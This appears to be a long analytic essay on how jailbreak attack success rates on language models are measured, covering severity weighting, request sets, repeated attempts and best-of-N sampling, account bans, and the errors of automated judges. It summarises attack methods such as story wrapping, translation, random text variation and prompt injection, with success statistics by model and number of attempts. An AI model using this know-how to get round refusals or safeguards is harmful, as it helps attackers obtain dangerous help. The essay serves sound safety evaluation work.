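Suppose two models are tested on the same 100 harmful requests. Model A complies with 20, all mild, such as requests for an insulting message. Model B complies with only 5, but all 5 are for help with mass-casualty weapons. The jailbreak success rate is four times as high for Model A (20% versus 5%), yet Model B may be more dangerous.

A weighted rate makes the hidden assumption visible:

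weighted rate = Σ wᵢJᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here Jᵢ is 1 if the model wrongly answers request i and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is the weight of that request. The ordinary success rate sets every weight to 1. If a mild request keeps a weight of 1 and a weapons request gets a weight of w, the numerators are 20 for A and 5w for B, so B scores worse than A when w exceeds 4. Few people would rate a mass-casualty attack as less than four times as bad as an insult.

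The weight should reflect likelihood as well as severity, because risk combines the two. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) also defines risk this way. If people make the mild requests 1,000 times as often, B is worse only if a weapons answer does more than 4,000 times as much expected harm as an answer to a mild request. That could be the case, but B's answers deserve very little weight if they are wrong or merely repeat an encyclopedia.

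Several groups have added severity to their scores. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (2025) rates the potential harm of an act from 1 to 10, with 10 reserved for existential harm. If these ratings were used as weights, existential harm would count only ten times as much as a safe outcome. In practice, the ratings have even less effect, because once a reply counts as harmful and compliant, its level of detail determines whether it is a success. *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) includes severity in the final score, but also lowers the score when a reply contains a legal or ethical disclaimer, which a fraudster can ignore. FORTRESS includes few trivial requests but uses no severity weights.

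No set of weights would satisfy everyone. Testers can partly avoid the problem by reporting each severity level separately. If one model does better at every level, no choice of weights between levels can reverse the order. Similarly, weighting the three FORTRESS domains differently would not change the order of Llama 3.1 405B, which scores between 22 and 24 in each, and DeepSeek-R1, which scores between 77 and 79. But averages can hide differences between topics. OpenAI's o3 scores 17.20 overall but 3.57 on illegal weapons, though the second score is based on only nine requests.

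### What people actually ask

The natural way to check a request set is to compare it with real conversations. *WildChat* (2024) collects a million ChatGPT conversations from users who agreed to share them. Many of the jailbreaks in it are exact copies of text that circulated online. One appeared 408 times, from 56 users, and succeeded about 61% of the time.

Golchin and Wetter argue that requests in AdvBench and HarmBench are unrealistic because they make their purpose obvious, with phrases such as "without getting caught" that even unskilled offenders would rarely use. Their word counts show that such phrases are common in the test sets, but not that they are rare in real misuse. WildChat gives some reason to doubt that they are rare, since people who paste in a well-known jailbreak are not being subtle, but a copied jailbreak reveals little about the wording of the request that goes with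 it.

The mix of topics probably differs too. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), more than half of OpenAI's safety-related prompts concern illicit behaviour, and the rest cover hate, erotic content and sensitive information, so the topics are far from equally represented. This mix describes OpenAI's experiments and may not match what its users ask. OpenAI also separates malicious prompts from dual-use ones, which have both harmful and legitimate uses.

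Chat logs are a good guide to how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use, but they are not enough for testing catastrophic misuse. Volunteers who know that researchers will read their chats are not a representative sample of criminals. WildChat used toxicity classifiers to find unsafe messages, but these are built to catch offensive language and could easily miss a polite question about a pathogen. The worst requests are also very rare. If one conversation in ten million sought help with a mass-casualty weapon, a log of one million would have only about a 10% chance of containing one. To cover such requests, testers have to start from a threat model and write examples that nobody has yet observed.

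### The case for broad, simple sets

Broad sets have advantages, and their users cite comparability most often. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes a tool that draws on sixteen sets with about 7,000 harmful prompts, and treats the success rate as comparable across models. Giving every model the same requests removes one source of unfairness, since no model gets an easier test. But it doesn't change the mix of requests, which was also the same for models A and B.

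A better argument is that mild requests can stand in for severe ones, but this holds only if developers protect all topics about equally. If refusal is one general tendency, an attack that defeats it on fraud should also defeat it on weapons, and testers would never need to handle the dangerous material. The Kimi K3.1 Pro result fits this, since a single piece of text worked in every domain. But when Song and colleagues tried two defences against attacks that run over several messages, the protection was uneven. Hacking requests went from among the most successful to among the least, while high-risk advice remained hard to block. On a model with defences like these, a success rate from advice requests would badly overstate how easily an attacker gets help with hacking. If a developer guarded mild topics better than severe ones, a success rate from mild requests would instead understate how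 easily an attacker gets help with severe ones.

Knight and colleagues note that a red teamer may spend hours finding a single vulnerability, while a language model can write hundreds of requests in minutes. These generated requests are good enough for a developer checking whether last night's training run broke the model's refusals. But a few dozen requests that specialists have matched to a threat model support a claim about danger better than thousands of near-copies do.

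Whether to keep severe requests private is harder to settle. A public list might teach attackers what to ask, and developers could train on it. Scale AI publishes only 500 of the 1,010 requests used in its *Fortress* leaderboard, to keep developers from training on the rest. For models that appear in both sets of results, adding the private requests typically lowered the risk scores by one to five points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still scored well below DeepSeek-R1. So sets of severe requests need not be fully public to be comparable. But outsiders can't inspect the private requests. Chouldechova and colleagues found the questions about dating apps only because Chu and colleagues had published their list. An independent reviewer with access to a private set could at least report how many of its requests are harmful, distinct and relevant to the stated threat model, without printing any of them.

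## How many attempts count as one success

To calculate a success rate, the tester must decide how many attempts each request gets. The one-shot rate is the chance that a single reply succeeds, averaged over the requests. The top-K rate is the share of requests for which at least one of K replies succeeds. Chouldechova and colleagues found that studies often define their success rate ambiguously and omit its calculation from their published code, so a reader may be unable to tell which of the two rates a table contains.

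### The arithmetic of trying again

Suppose every reply to a request has the same chance p of success, and the replies are independent of one another. One reply fails with probability 1 − p, and all K fail with probability (1 − p)^K. So

Pr(at least one success in K tries) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

If each try independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1% for one try, about 60% for 90 tries and 98% for 392. The attack and the model are the same in all three cases.

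*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of repeated attacks, points out that K tries are meaningful only if they are genuinely different attempts, which requires some randomness in the attack, the model or its defences. At temperature zero, a model gives nearly the same reply each time, so a hundred tries may add little to the first. The study recommends dividing the number of distinct replies to each request by the number of tries. A result near 1 means that the tries differed.

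A tester who has kept the replies can calculate the rate for any smaller K without running anything again. If M stored replies to a request include k successes, a random K of them include at least one success with probability

1 − C(M − k, K) / C(M, K)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Two successes in 100 replies make a one-shot rate of 2% and a top-10 rate of 19%. Researchers who publish the counts for each request therefore let readers choose K for themselves.

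### Best of 392 against one

In 2023, Huang and colleagues compared their attack, which varies the settings a model uses to generate replies, with an older one called GCG, which adds an optimised string of text to the request. On Llama 2 13B Chat, their attack scored 0.89 and GCG scored 0.31. Chouldechova and colleagues found from the experiment's description that the scores were based on different numbers of replies. GCG got one reply per request, after 500 steps of optimisation. The new attack got 392 replies per request, eight under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge.

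By the formula above, a request that succeeds 1% of the time would almost always count as a success for the new attack and almost never for GCG. A fairer test would have given GCG 392 replies as well, using the strings from its intermediate steps. The new attack might still have won that test, but we can't tell from the published numbers.

Chu and colleagues' comparison of 17 jailbreaks has the same flaw. They gave each jailbreak about 50 tries per request, but sent the requests without a jailbreak only once. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 requests without a jailbreak to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, and got at least one successful reply for 83% of them. That is close to the 88% that the best jailbreak reached on that model in the original study, where most of the other jailbreaks were below 60%.

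The 83% is poor evidence that Llama 2 is dangerous, because the judge was not identical to the original one, the temperature of 2.0 was far above ordinary settings, and some of the 160 requests were harmless to begin with. It is still good evidence that a jailbreak needs a baseline with the same number of tries, which anyone introducing a new attack can easily run.

Nguyen and colleagues avoided the objection about temperature by using 0.8, the default in a popular program for running models at home. They sent 50 AdvBench requests, with no attack applied, to Llama 2 7B Chat 100 times each. With one try, none of the 50 succeeded under any of their three judges. With 100 tries, the success rate was 100% under a judge that looks for refusal phrases, 80% under a trained classifier, and 50% under a language model that scores how specific and convincing the answer is. An informal check by hand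 put it at about 42%. Some of the replies were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request, and false positives accumulate over 100 tries just as real successes do, but even the lowest of these figures is well above zero.

### The same 2%, two different models

The formula describes a single request. It can be badly misleading when applied to a whole test set, because some requests are much more likely to succeed than others.

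Two models with the same one-shot success rate can have very different success rates over repeated attempts. Suppose one model has a 2% chance of answering any harmful request on each independent try, while another always answers 2% of the requests and never answers the rest. Both have a one-shot rate of 2%. The top-100 rate, which is the share of requests answered at least once in 100 tries, is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%, for the first model and still 2% for the second.

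For a given one-shot success rate, the success rate after K tries is highest when every request is equally likely to succeed. The share of requests that fail on all K tries is the average of (1 − p)^K, where p is a request's chance of succeeding on one try. Because that curve bends upward, unequal values of p leave a larger share of failures than equal values with the same average (Jensen's inequality). Putting the one-shot rate into the formula therefore gives an upper bound on the success rate after K tries, as long as the tries are independent.

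Real systems fall between the two. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from the security firm Gray Swan on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. A strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every target had been equally vulnerable, the formula would give 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The observed rate is slightly lower than this at ten attempts and much lower at a hundred, as one would expect if some targets fall quickly and others hardly ever do.

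Uneven vulnerability also explains why temperature can affect the one-shot and top-49 rates differently. Chouldechova and colleagues took 49 replies to each of 100 requests under each of 49 settings. The one-shot rate stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, yet the top-49 rate climbed as the temperature rose. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed, but others went from almost no chance of success to a slight one. These changes roughly cancelled out in the one-shot rate, but over 49 tries, a slight chance per try adds up to a much larger chance of at least one success.

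Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of plain repetition in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They sent 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, without a jailbreak, to five small open-weight models. For each request, they compared each model's single most predictable reply with 10,000 random ones.

| Model | Requests answered harmfully, one reply | At least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
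|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Phi-4 is nearly level with Llama 3.1 8B after one reply per request and far ahead of it after 10,000. Llama and Qwen tie after one reply, then Qwen answers more of the requests up to about 1,000 replies each, and Llama answers more after that. Anyone ranking these models by safety would have to specify the number of replies per request.

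### When the budget decides the winner

The number of attempts allowed can also change which attack ranks higher. Nguyen and colleagues tested two attacks on Vicuna 7B, an older open model. DeepInception, which wraps the request in a story, originally got one reply per request. The other attack rewrites the request repeatedly, in five separate searches of up to five rounds, so it got up to 25 replies. Its success rate was 64%, compared with 32% for DeepInception. When the researchers allowed both attacks at most five replies per request, DeepInception's rate rose to 66% and the rewriting attack's fell to 16%.

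Other things changed along with the number of replies. Rewriting went from five searches to one, so it also had fewer starting points, and each of its rounds uses extra model calls that the reply count leaves out. Nguyen and colleagues say they can't separate these effects, and they didn't repeat the whole experiment to see how much the rates vary by chance. Still, with 50 requests, a change of 82 points is too large to attribute to chance.

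DeepInception's success rate rose from 32% with one try to 66% with five. If all requests had been equally vulnerable, five tries would have produced at least one success for about 85% of them, so the lower observed rate again suggests that some requests are more vulnerable than others.

Rankings of attacks can reverse even without such complications. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared an attack that makes random changes to the text of a request with one that uses a model trained to write attacks. Against GPT-4.1 mini, the trained attacker had the higher success rate on the first try. The random changes had overtaken it by 15 tries, and after 1,000 they had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the trained attacker. This is probably because the trained attacker does very well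 on some requests and keeps failing on others, while random changes have a small chance of success on nearly all of them.

A single attack name may also cover many versions. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) tested nine versions of a well-known attack called PAIR on Mistral 7B, combining three templates with three search lengths. The average version succeeded on 39.7% of requests and the best on 69%, but at the longest search length, at least one template succeeded on 88%. For another attack, with 36 versions, the corresponding figures were 16%, 81% and 100%.

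Maple and colleagues recommend that defenders use the combined success rate for all the templates, because it includes every request that any of them can break. That is sensible for deciding what to fix. But using three templates also means making three attempts, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts rather than from differences between the templates. Running the best template three times would show how much.

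### Predicting many attempts from a few

Running thousands of tries on every request is expensive, so several groups have tried to predict the result from a smaller number. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, sent randomly varied copies of 159 harmful requests to the leading models of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain wording. With 100 varied copies of each request the rate was 41%, and with 10,000 it was 78%. The researchers read every reply that the automated judge had flagged, so these are not just a judge's mistakes. The growth roughly followed a power law,

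−log(top-K rate) = a × K^(−b)

in which a and b are numbers fitted to each model. Using only the first 1,000 tries, they could predict the final rate with an average error of 4.6 percentage points.

Feng and colleagues attribute the curve to uneven vulnerability. The hardest requests cause errors when researchers predict the top-1,000 rate by trying each request 100 times, estimating its p from the results and applying the formula. A request with p = 0.001 has a 90% chance of producing no success in 100 tries. Its estimated p would then be zero, implying that it will never succeed, but it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 tries.

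Feng and colleagues instead assume that the values of p across requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. They estimate both from all the requests together, so a request with no successes still counts as one that might succeed later. For large K, the share of unbroken requests then shrinks in proportion to K^(−α), and a rate measured at n tries gives a prediction for K:

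top-K rate ≈ 1 − (1 − top-n rate) × (n/K)^α

If 60% of requests have succeeded after 100 tries and α is 0.4, the predicted success rate after 1,000 tries is 84%. A small α means that many requests have almost no chance of succeeding, so the rate rises slowly. Across twelve combinations of attack, model and judge, predictions for 1,000 tries based on data from 100 tries were off by 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12 points for the obvious method.

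Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the power law. In experiments on small open models, the exponent kept growing with the number of tries without settling. Biroli's alternative implies fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution does. When it was fitted on up to 100 variations of each request and extended to 10,000, its estimate of the share of unbroken requests was off by a factor of about 1.2 for two Qwen models, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for Feng and colleagues' method. This difference matters less for the success rate itself, since few requests were left unbroken by then, than for a developer who wants to know how many requests are still safe. Most of these experiments added noise to the model's internal representation of a request, which requires access to the weights, but a smaller test with altered text gave similar results.

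Two other findings from this work affect how to read any such curve. First, the list of requests is finite, so once attacks have succeeded on all but the hardest request, the shape of the curve reflects that request and not the model in general. Second, if the typical request stays equally hard, more variation in difficulty between requests helps an attacker with few tries, because some requests are easier, but hurts an attacker with many tries, because a few requests take a very large number of tries to break.

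Angell and colleagues take a different route to rare successes. They alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful replies more often, collect those replies, and weight each one by how likely it was under the original model:

estimate of p = (1/k) Σ [P(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ)

Here k is the number of replies, P and Q are the probabilities that the original and altered models give to reply xᵢ, and h is 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 if not. A harmful reply that the alteration made a thousand times more likely counts as a thousandth of a harmful reply. With 500 replies, the researchers could estimate probabilities of around one in ten thousand. The method needs the model's weights, so developers could use it on their own models but most outside testers couldn't.

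They used it to show that p depends heavily on the exact wording of a request. Differences in wording that two users might produce by chance often changed the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, rewording raised it from about one in a million to 19%. Testing a request by repeating it word for word can therefore greatly understate a person's chance of getting a harmful reply by asking in a few different ways, and a prediction fitted to one wording does not apply to another.

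### Luck and repeatability

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small models, 20 times each, with different temperatures and random seeds. For 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model, the 20 replies did not all get the same label (refusal, partial help or full compliance). If replies vary this much, some successes and refusals in a one-shot test are due to chance. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply's label matched the label from all 20 combined 92.5% of the time.

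That agreement with the usual answer is mostly reassuring for estimating an average. Instability also varied widely by topic, affecting 89% of requests about copyright, 22% of those about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. Repeated tries will therefore turn up many successes on requests where even the model's developers may be unsure what it should do. But an attacker doesn't need the model's usual answer. If a model refuses a request 17 times out of 20, a patient attacker still gets three answers.

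The opposite standard is to require success every time. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, all K tries succeed with probability p^K, so a prompt that works 80% of the time succeeds ten times in a row only 11% of the time. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) argue that a prompt that works reliably is more dangerous than one that worked once by chance. When they required ten harmful verdicts in a row, success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points. But the drop disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to zero, so it came from the judge's inconsistency and is little evidence of how reliably the attacks worked.

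More direct evidence comes from Hughes and colleagues, who found that a successful prompt produced harmful output only about 20% of the time when they sent it again. This low repeatability is a problem for someone who wants to share a working prompt or needs help with a long series of steps, but not for someone who wants one answer and already has it. Someone who needs repeatability could rely on the jailbreak of Kimi K3.1 Pro, where the same text worked on up to 99.4% of requests, but not on one lucky success among 10,000 attempts.

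### Which attackers get K attempts

AI companies have not settled on a standard number of attempts, K. VentureBeat compared their safety reports and found that Anthropic published rates for up to 200 attempts with Claude Opus 4.5, while OpenAI mostly published single-attempt rates. It matched single-attempt rates to phishing campaigns, which reach millions of people once each, and multi-attempt rates to state-backed groups, which can run thousands of variations against one target.

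For the phishing campaign, the one-shot rate is the right one, but it has to be multiplied by the number of targets. At p = 0.01, a million attempts produce about 10,000 successes. The same multiplication applies to a developer concerned with the combined risk from all its users. Angell and colleagues note that if a model receives a million requests a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply, it will produce about one harmful reply a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) develops ways to forecast such totals from a small set of test queries, assuming that future queries will resemble past ones.

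Feng and colleagues argue that the rate at large K is the more faithful measure of operational risk from an attacker with one goal and plenty of time. Repeated tries are cheap. Hughes and colleagues spent $9 on 100 tries with GPT-4o and succeeded on half of the requests. A determined attacker also learns from failures, so later tries work better than the independent ones in the formula. *Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested newer Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests and found that fixed disguises hardly worked any more. The best adaptive search still succeeded on 11.5% of requests to Claude Opus 4.8, and a one-shot test with a fixed attack would have missed most of those successes.

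Safeguards around the model can limit how many attempts an attacker gets or make each attempt less likely to succeed. VentureBeat reports that in tests where Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen, the success rate of prompt injection was 17.8% on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Added safeguards lowered the rate by the 200th attempt to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed even without the added safeguards.

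Closing accounts works differently. Suppose that after each failed try the company closes the attacker's account with probability b. The attacker's chance of succeeding before that happens is

p / (p + b − pb)

If each attempt has a probability p = 0.01 of succeeding and each failed attempt has a probability b = 0.05 of getting the account banned, an attacker with one account has about a 17% chance of succeeding before being banned. With unlimited attempts, success would be practically certain. Ten accounts raise the chance to 84%, and if p is 0.2, one account is enough for an 83% chance. Bans therefore protect best against requests that already rarely succeed, and only if new accounts are hard to get. They offer no protection once an attacker has downloaded the model's weights. For a hosted model, a success rate based on 10,000 attempts that nobody tried to detect or stop may not describe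 any real attacker.

A top-K rate also rests on the assumption that the attacker can recognise the successful reply. In the test, the judge does this for them. Suppose a model refuses 95% of the time, gives a convincing but wrong answer 4% of the time and gives a correct one 1% of the time. After 100 tries there is a 63% chance of at least one correct answer, and after 1,000 it is nearly certain. But an attacker who can't tell the answers apart and picks at random from those that aren't refusals will be right only 20% of the time, however many tries they make, because more tries add correct and wrong answers in the same proportion.

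An attacker who gets several answers must work out which one is correct, and how hard that is depends on the task. A hacker can run a piece of code and see at once whether it works, so for code the top-K rate is close to the attacker's actual success rate. Checking a laboratory procedure may take weeks and require materials and skills that the attacker hoped to do without by using the model. An attacker might still look for details that recur across the answers, which would help if the wrong answers contain different mistakes, but not if the model makes the same mistake every time.

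## How judges decide that an attack succeeded

In a test, the judge sorts successful replies from failed ones, which a real attacker would have to do alone. Researchers usually can't afford to have experts read thousands of replies, so they use a cheaper method, and its mistakes end up in their results.

### What each kind of judge looks for

The simplest judge checks a reply against a list of refusal phrases, like the one that came with AdvBench. It costs almost nothing to run and always judges the same reply the same way. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, calls it a weak proxy for compliance, because a reply can avoid every phrase on the list and still contain nothing useful. Some researchers have used classifiers that detect toxic language or unsafe content, but a reply can be full of insults without helping anyone.

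Other classifiers are trained specifically for this task. HarmBench's judge, a version of Llama 2 13B, takes the reply and a description of the harmful behaviour as input and predicts whether the reply is an example of that behaviour.

A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model given written instructions, which vary a lot. JailbreakBench's judge gives a single overall verdict. JailbreakRadar, Chu and colleagues' comparison of 17 jailbreaks, requires that a reply add something to the prompt, stay on topic, and either give some of the requested information or show willingness to give it. StrongREJECT uses a rubric. JADES breaks the harmful request into weighted sub-questions, finds the sentences in the reply relevant to each one, and combines the scores. JailMeter first extracts the relevant parts of a reply and judges only those, so that the jailbreak's disguise is less likely to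 affect the verdict.

All of these are usually checked against human judgments, but people need instructions too and don't always agree. For JailbreakQR, one of the two datasets Mu used, three annotators labelled each reply as failed, partially successful or successful. Their agreement score was 0.823, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

### How judge errors change the rate

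Let a be the true success rate. A judge with true positive rate TPR flags that share of the real successes, which contributes TPR × a to the reported rate. It also flags a share FPR of the failures, which make up 1 − a of the replies. On average, then,

expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally vulnerable systems can get different success rates from the same judge. Suppose each system has a true success rate of 0.50, or 50 real successes in every 100 replies. On the first system's replies, the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30, so it flags 45 successes and 15 failures, for a reported rate of 0.60. On the second system's replies, the TPR is 0.76 and the FPR is 0.16, so it flags 38 successes and 8 failures, for a reported rate of 0.46. The judge's errors cause the entire 14-point gap, but readers of a paper that reported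 only the judge's accuracy would have no reason to doubt it, because the judge labels 80 of 100 replies correctly in both cases.

Judges' error rates do seem to differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite earlier research finding that Claude 2.1 had an unusual way of responding safely, which both a rule-based judge and GPT-4 often misclassified as harmful. They also cite evidence that language models favour their own writing when they act as judges. Error rates can also differ between attacks. An attack that adds strings of nonsense to a request may be more likely to get a rambling, made-up reply, which some judges count as a success.

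If the error rates are known, solving the formula for a removes the bias:

a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Both systems in the example then have a corrected rate of 0.5, since (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 = (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 = 0.5. The correction fails if TPR equals FPR, because such a judge flags successes and failures at the same rate, so its labels contain no information about which attacks succeeded.

False positives do the most damage when real successes are rare, as they are for a well-defended model. They also accumulate over repeated attempts. Take a model that never gives harmful help and a judge that wrongly flags 1% of its replies. If each request gets 100 tries and the errors are independent, the share of requests with at least one false success is

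1 − (1 − 0.01)^100 ≈ 63%

Keeping that share below 5% would require a judge with a false positive rate of about 0.05%. The judge's errors are unlikely to be independent, because a judge that misclassifies one reply to a request will tend to misclassify similar ones. For a given average error rate, this clustering makes the 63% an upper bound, for the same reason that uneven vulnerability slows the growth of a top-K rate.

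A baseline test puts an upper limit on how often the judging mistook a plain refusal for help. Kimi K3.1 Pro's 0.3%, for example, shows that FAR.AI's judging rarely made this mistake. The test gives little evidence of how the judging would treat a confused or evasive reply written under a jailbreak, because a model that refuses outright produces few such replies.

### The same attack under different judges

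Nguyen and colleagues at the University of Oldenburg found the most extreme disagreement when they tested eight attacks on three open-weight models. One attack translates each request into a less widely used language and translates the reply back into English. Testing 50 requests on each of the three models produced 150 cases to judge.

| Judge | Cases labelled successful | Rate | Rank among the eight attacks |
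|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 144 of 150 | 96.0% | First |
| Trained classifier | 94 of 150 | 62.7% | First |
| Qwen3 with StrongREJECT's instructions | 4 of 150 | 2.7% | Last |

The replies help explain the gap. Of the 50 Vicuna replies the researchers reviewed, 31 only translated the request back into English, apparently because the model interpreted the prompt as a translation task. These replies don't help anyone, but checking for refusal phrases still counts them as successful attacks.

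The Qwen3 judge counted far more successes than the trained classifier on two attacks, so it is not simply the strictest judge. For DeepInception, which wraps a request in a story, the classifier found no successes in 150 cases and Qwen3 found 56. For an attack based on persuasion, the classifier found 10 and Qwen3 found 79. Nobody had checked Qwen3's verdicts against human labels in this setting, and Qwen3 had also written the persuasive prompts whose results it judged. When an attack produced several replies, the judges also differed in how they chose among them, which may explain part of the gap. The choice of judge changed the ranking of attacks in this study, but Vicuna was the most vulnerable of the three models under every judge.

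Commercial users often see these rates in the output of vulnerability scanners, programs that run a large collection of attacks and print a score for each. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) examined Garak, an open-source scanner whose built-in judges mostly apply fixed rules. They ran 25 categories of attack against three models, then had Grok 4.1 judge the same replies. Grok and Garak's judges disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of the 25 categories. The disagreement rate ranged from 1.3% to 97% across categories and exceeded 50% in six.

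Erez and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to check whether the rules or Grok was right. In the 22 disputed categories, it agreed with the rules 72% of the time and with Grok 89%. GPT-5.2 is also a language model and may make some of the same mistakes as Grok, but it matched one researcher's hand labels on 93% of 200 replies. The rules were still more accurate in four categories. Rules can work well when success means producing a particular piece of text, because a program can search for that text directly.

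*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compares judges with three human annotators on 596 replies from HarmBench's validation set. The annotators labelled about 45% of the replies harmful by majority vote. The paper reports each judge's true positive rate and its precision, the share of flagged replies that are successes. Together these figures imply the success rate each judge would have reported.

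| Judge | True positive rate | Precision | Implied success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (majority vote) | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 84% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, prompted | 65% | 81% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, prompted | 17% | 94% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, prompted | 6% | 89% | 3% |

A model that looks alarming under the first automated judge would look nearly safe under the last. The prompted judges are small models, and Gao didn't tune their instructions, so these results are a poor guide to how a leading model would judge with a careful rubric. The classifier also had an advantage, because this dataset was made to validate it. Gao's comparison is still useful evidence against the common assumption that automated judges always exaggerate, since three of these four would have made the attacks look weaker than they were.

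### A coin flip?

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four automated judges against human labels. The researchers used 100 HarmBench requests, ran five attack methods on four open-weight models, and collected 6,642 human labels. These rated replies from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful. The automated judges then labelled a subset of 2,746 replies, half harmful and half not, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Many of the results were not much better. For example, when requests were sent without an attack, the HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies and 58% of the larger Gemma model's.

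A badly placed threshold can't explain this. JailJudge, one of the judges, gives each reply a score, which should at least be higher for harmful replies than for harmless ones. When the researchers randomly paired a harmful and a harmless reply from Llama 3.1 8B, JailJudge scored the harmful one higher 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

The paper gives the total number of labels as 6,442 in one passage, but its two batches, 2,370 from the researchers and 4,272 from a labelling company, add up to 6,642. It also describes 1,437 harmful replies as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%. These percentages are swapped, since 1,437 is 22% of 6,642. The corrected percentages also fit the paper's remark that there were fewer replies at each higher score.

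The corrected figure makes the result look worse for StrongREJECT's trained scoring model in particular. To save effort, the researchers had people label only replies that this model had flagged as harmful. If 22% of those were harmful, nearly four in five of its positive verdicts in this sample were wrong. But the sample is unusual because one of the attacks makes up to 10,000 tries per request, and searching that many replies for ones a judge will flag is a very effective way to find its mistakes. Suppose 10 of 10,000 replies are real successes, and the judge catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 0.5% of failures. It will flag 9 real successes and about 50 failures, so only about 15% of its positive verdicts will be correct, even though its error rates are low.

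Labelling only flagged replies also removed the easy cases. Most failed attacks end in a plain refusal, which nearly any judge can recognise. If 900 of 1,000 replies are plain refusals that the judge labels correctly, and it guesses at random on the 100 hard ones, it is still 95% accurate overall. A judge can therefore perform near chance on hard cases and still have the high accuracy that developers report. But if 22 of the 100 hard replies are real successes, the judge will flag about 50, giving a success rate of about 5%, more than twice the true rate of 2.2%.

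Mu's comparison is the best evidence that judges can do better than the coin-flip result suggests. It tested six judges on 400 labelled replies from JailbreakQR and 330 from JailMeter-Eva. JADES did best on both, with accuracies of 92.3% and 95.2% and false positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. StrongREJECT's rubric came second, with accuracies of 89.5% and 93.0%, and HarmBench's classifier came third. All the judges that need a general-purpose model used the same one, so the differences mostly reflect the methods. JailMeter-Eva leaves out explicit refusals, so easy cases alone can't explain the good results.

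JADES beat JailMeter both on JailbreakQR, which JADES introduced, and on JailMeter-Eva, which JailMeter introduced, so its lead does not seem to come only from being tested on its own dataset. The order of the judges was broadly the same on both datasets, which is some evidence that a good judging method stays good when the attacks and target models change.

All three of these studies tested HarmBench's classifier. It was about 90% accurate in Gao's, 88% on JailbreakQR in Mu's, and sometimes worse than chance in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. Each study used different replies, and a judge's accuracy depends on the replies it scores, so researchers can't assume that the accuracy reported in an earlier paper holds for a new attack.

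Mu's results also show that a judge can get the overall success rate nearly right while misclassifying many replies. On JailMeter-Eva, JailbreakBench's judge had an accuracy of 85.5% and a precision of 64.7%, which implies roughly 30 false alarms and 18 missed successes among the 330 replies. These errors partly cancel, giving a success rate of 26% when people found 22%. They would not cancel on a safer model. With the same error rates and a true success rate of 2%, the judge would report about 13%.

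### Chance, bias and definitions

Judges can disagree for reasons that call for different remedies. One reason is chance, since a prompted judge with a temperature above zero may label the same reply differently on different runs, as Monteuuis and colleagues' judge did. Other judges are very consistent. When Gao ran a compressed copy of HarmBench's classifier, it gave the same verdict as the original on 98.7% of replies.

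When a judge reverses some of its labels at random, the errors pull every success rate towards 50%. Unlike chance errors in some other measurements, they do not average out over a large test. If a judge reverses 5% of its labels, a model that never gives harmful help will get a success rate of about 5%, however many requests the test includes. Running the judge several times on each reply and taking the majority verdict reduces the problem.

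Bias is error that repeats. For example, the list of refusal phrases counts a translated request as a success every time, and repeating the test only makes the wrong answer look more certain. A judge that always makes the same mistake can therefore look reliable to anyone who checks only whether its verdicts change. The way to find bias is to compare the judge's verdicts with human labels. The TPR and FPR in the formula mostly describe this kind of error.

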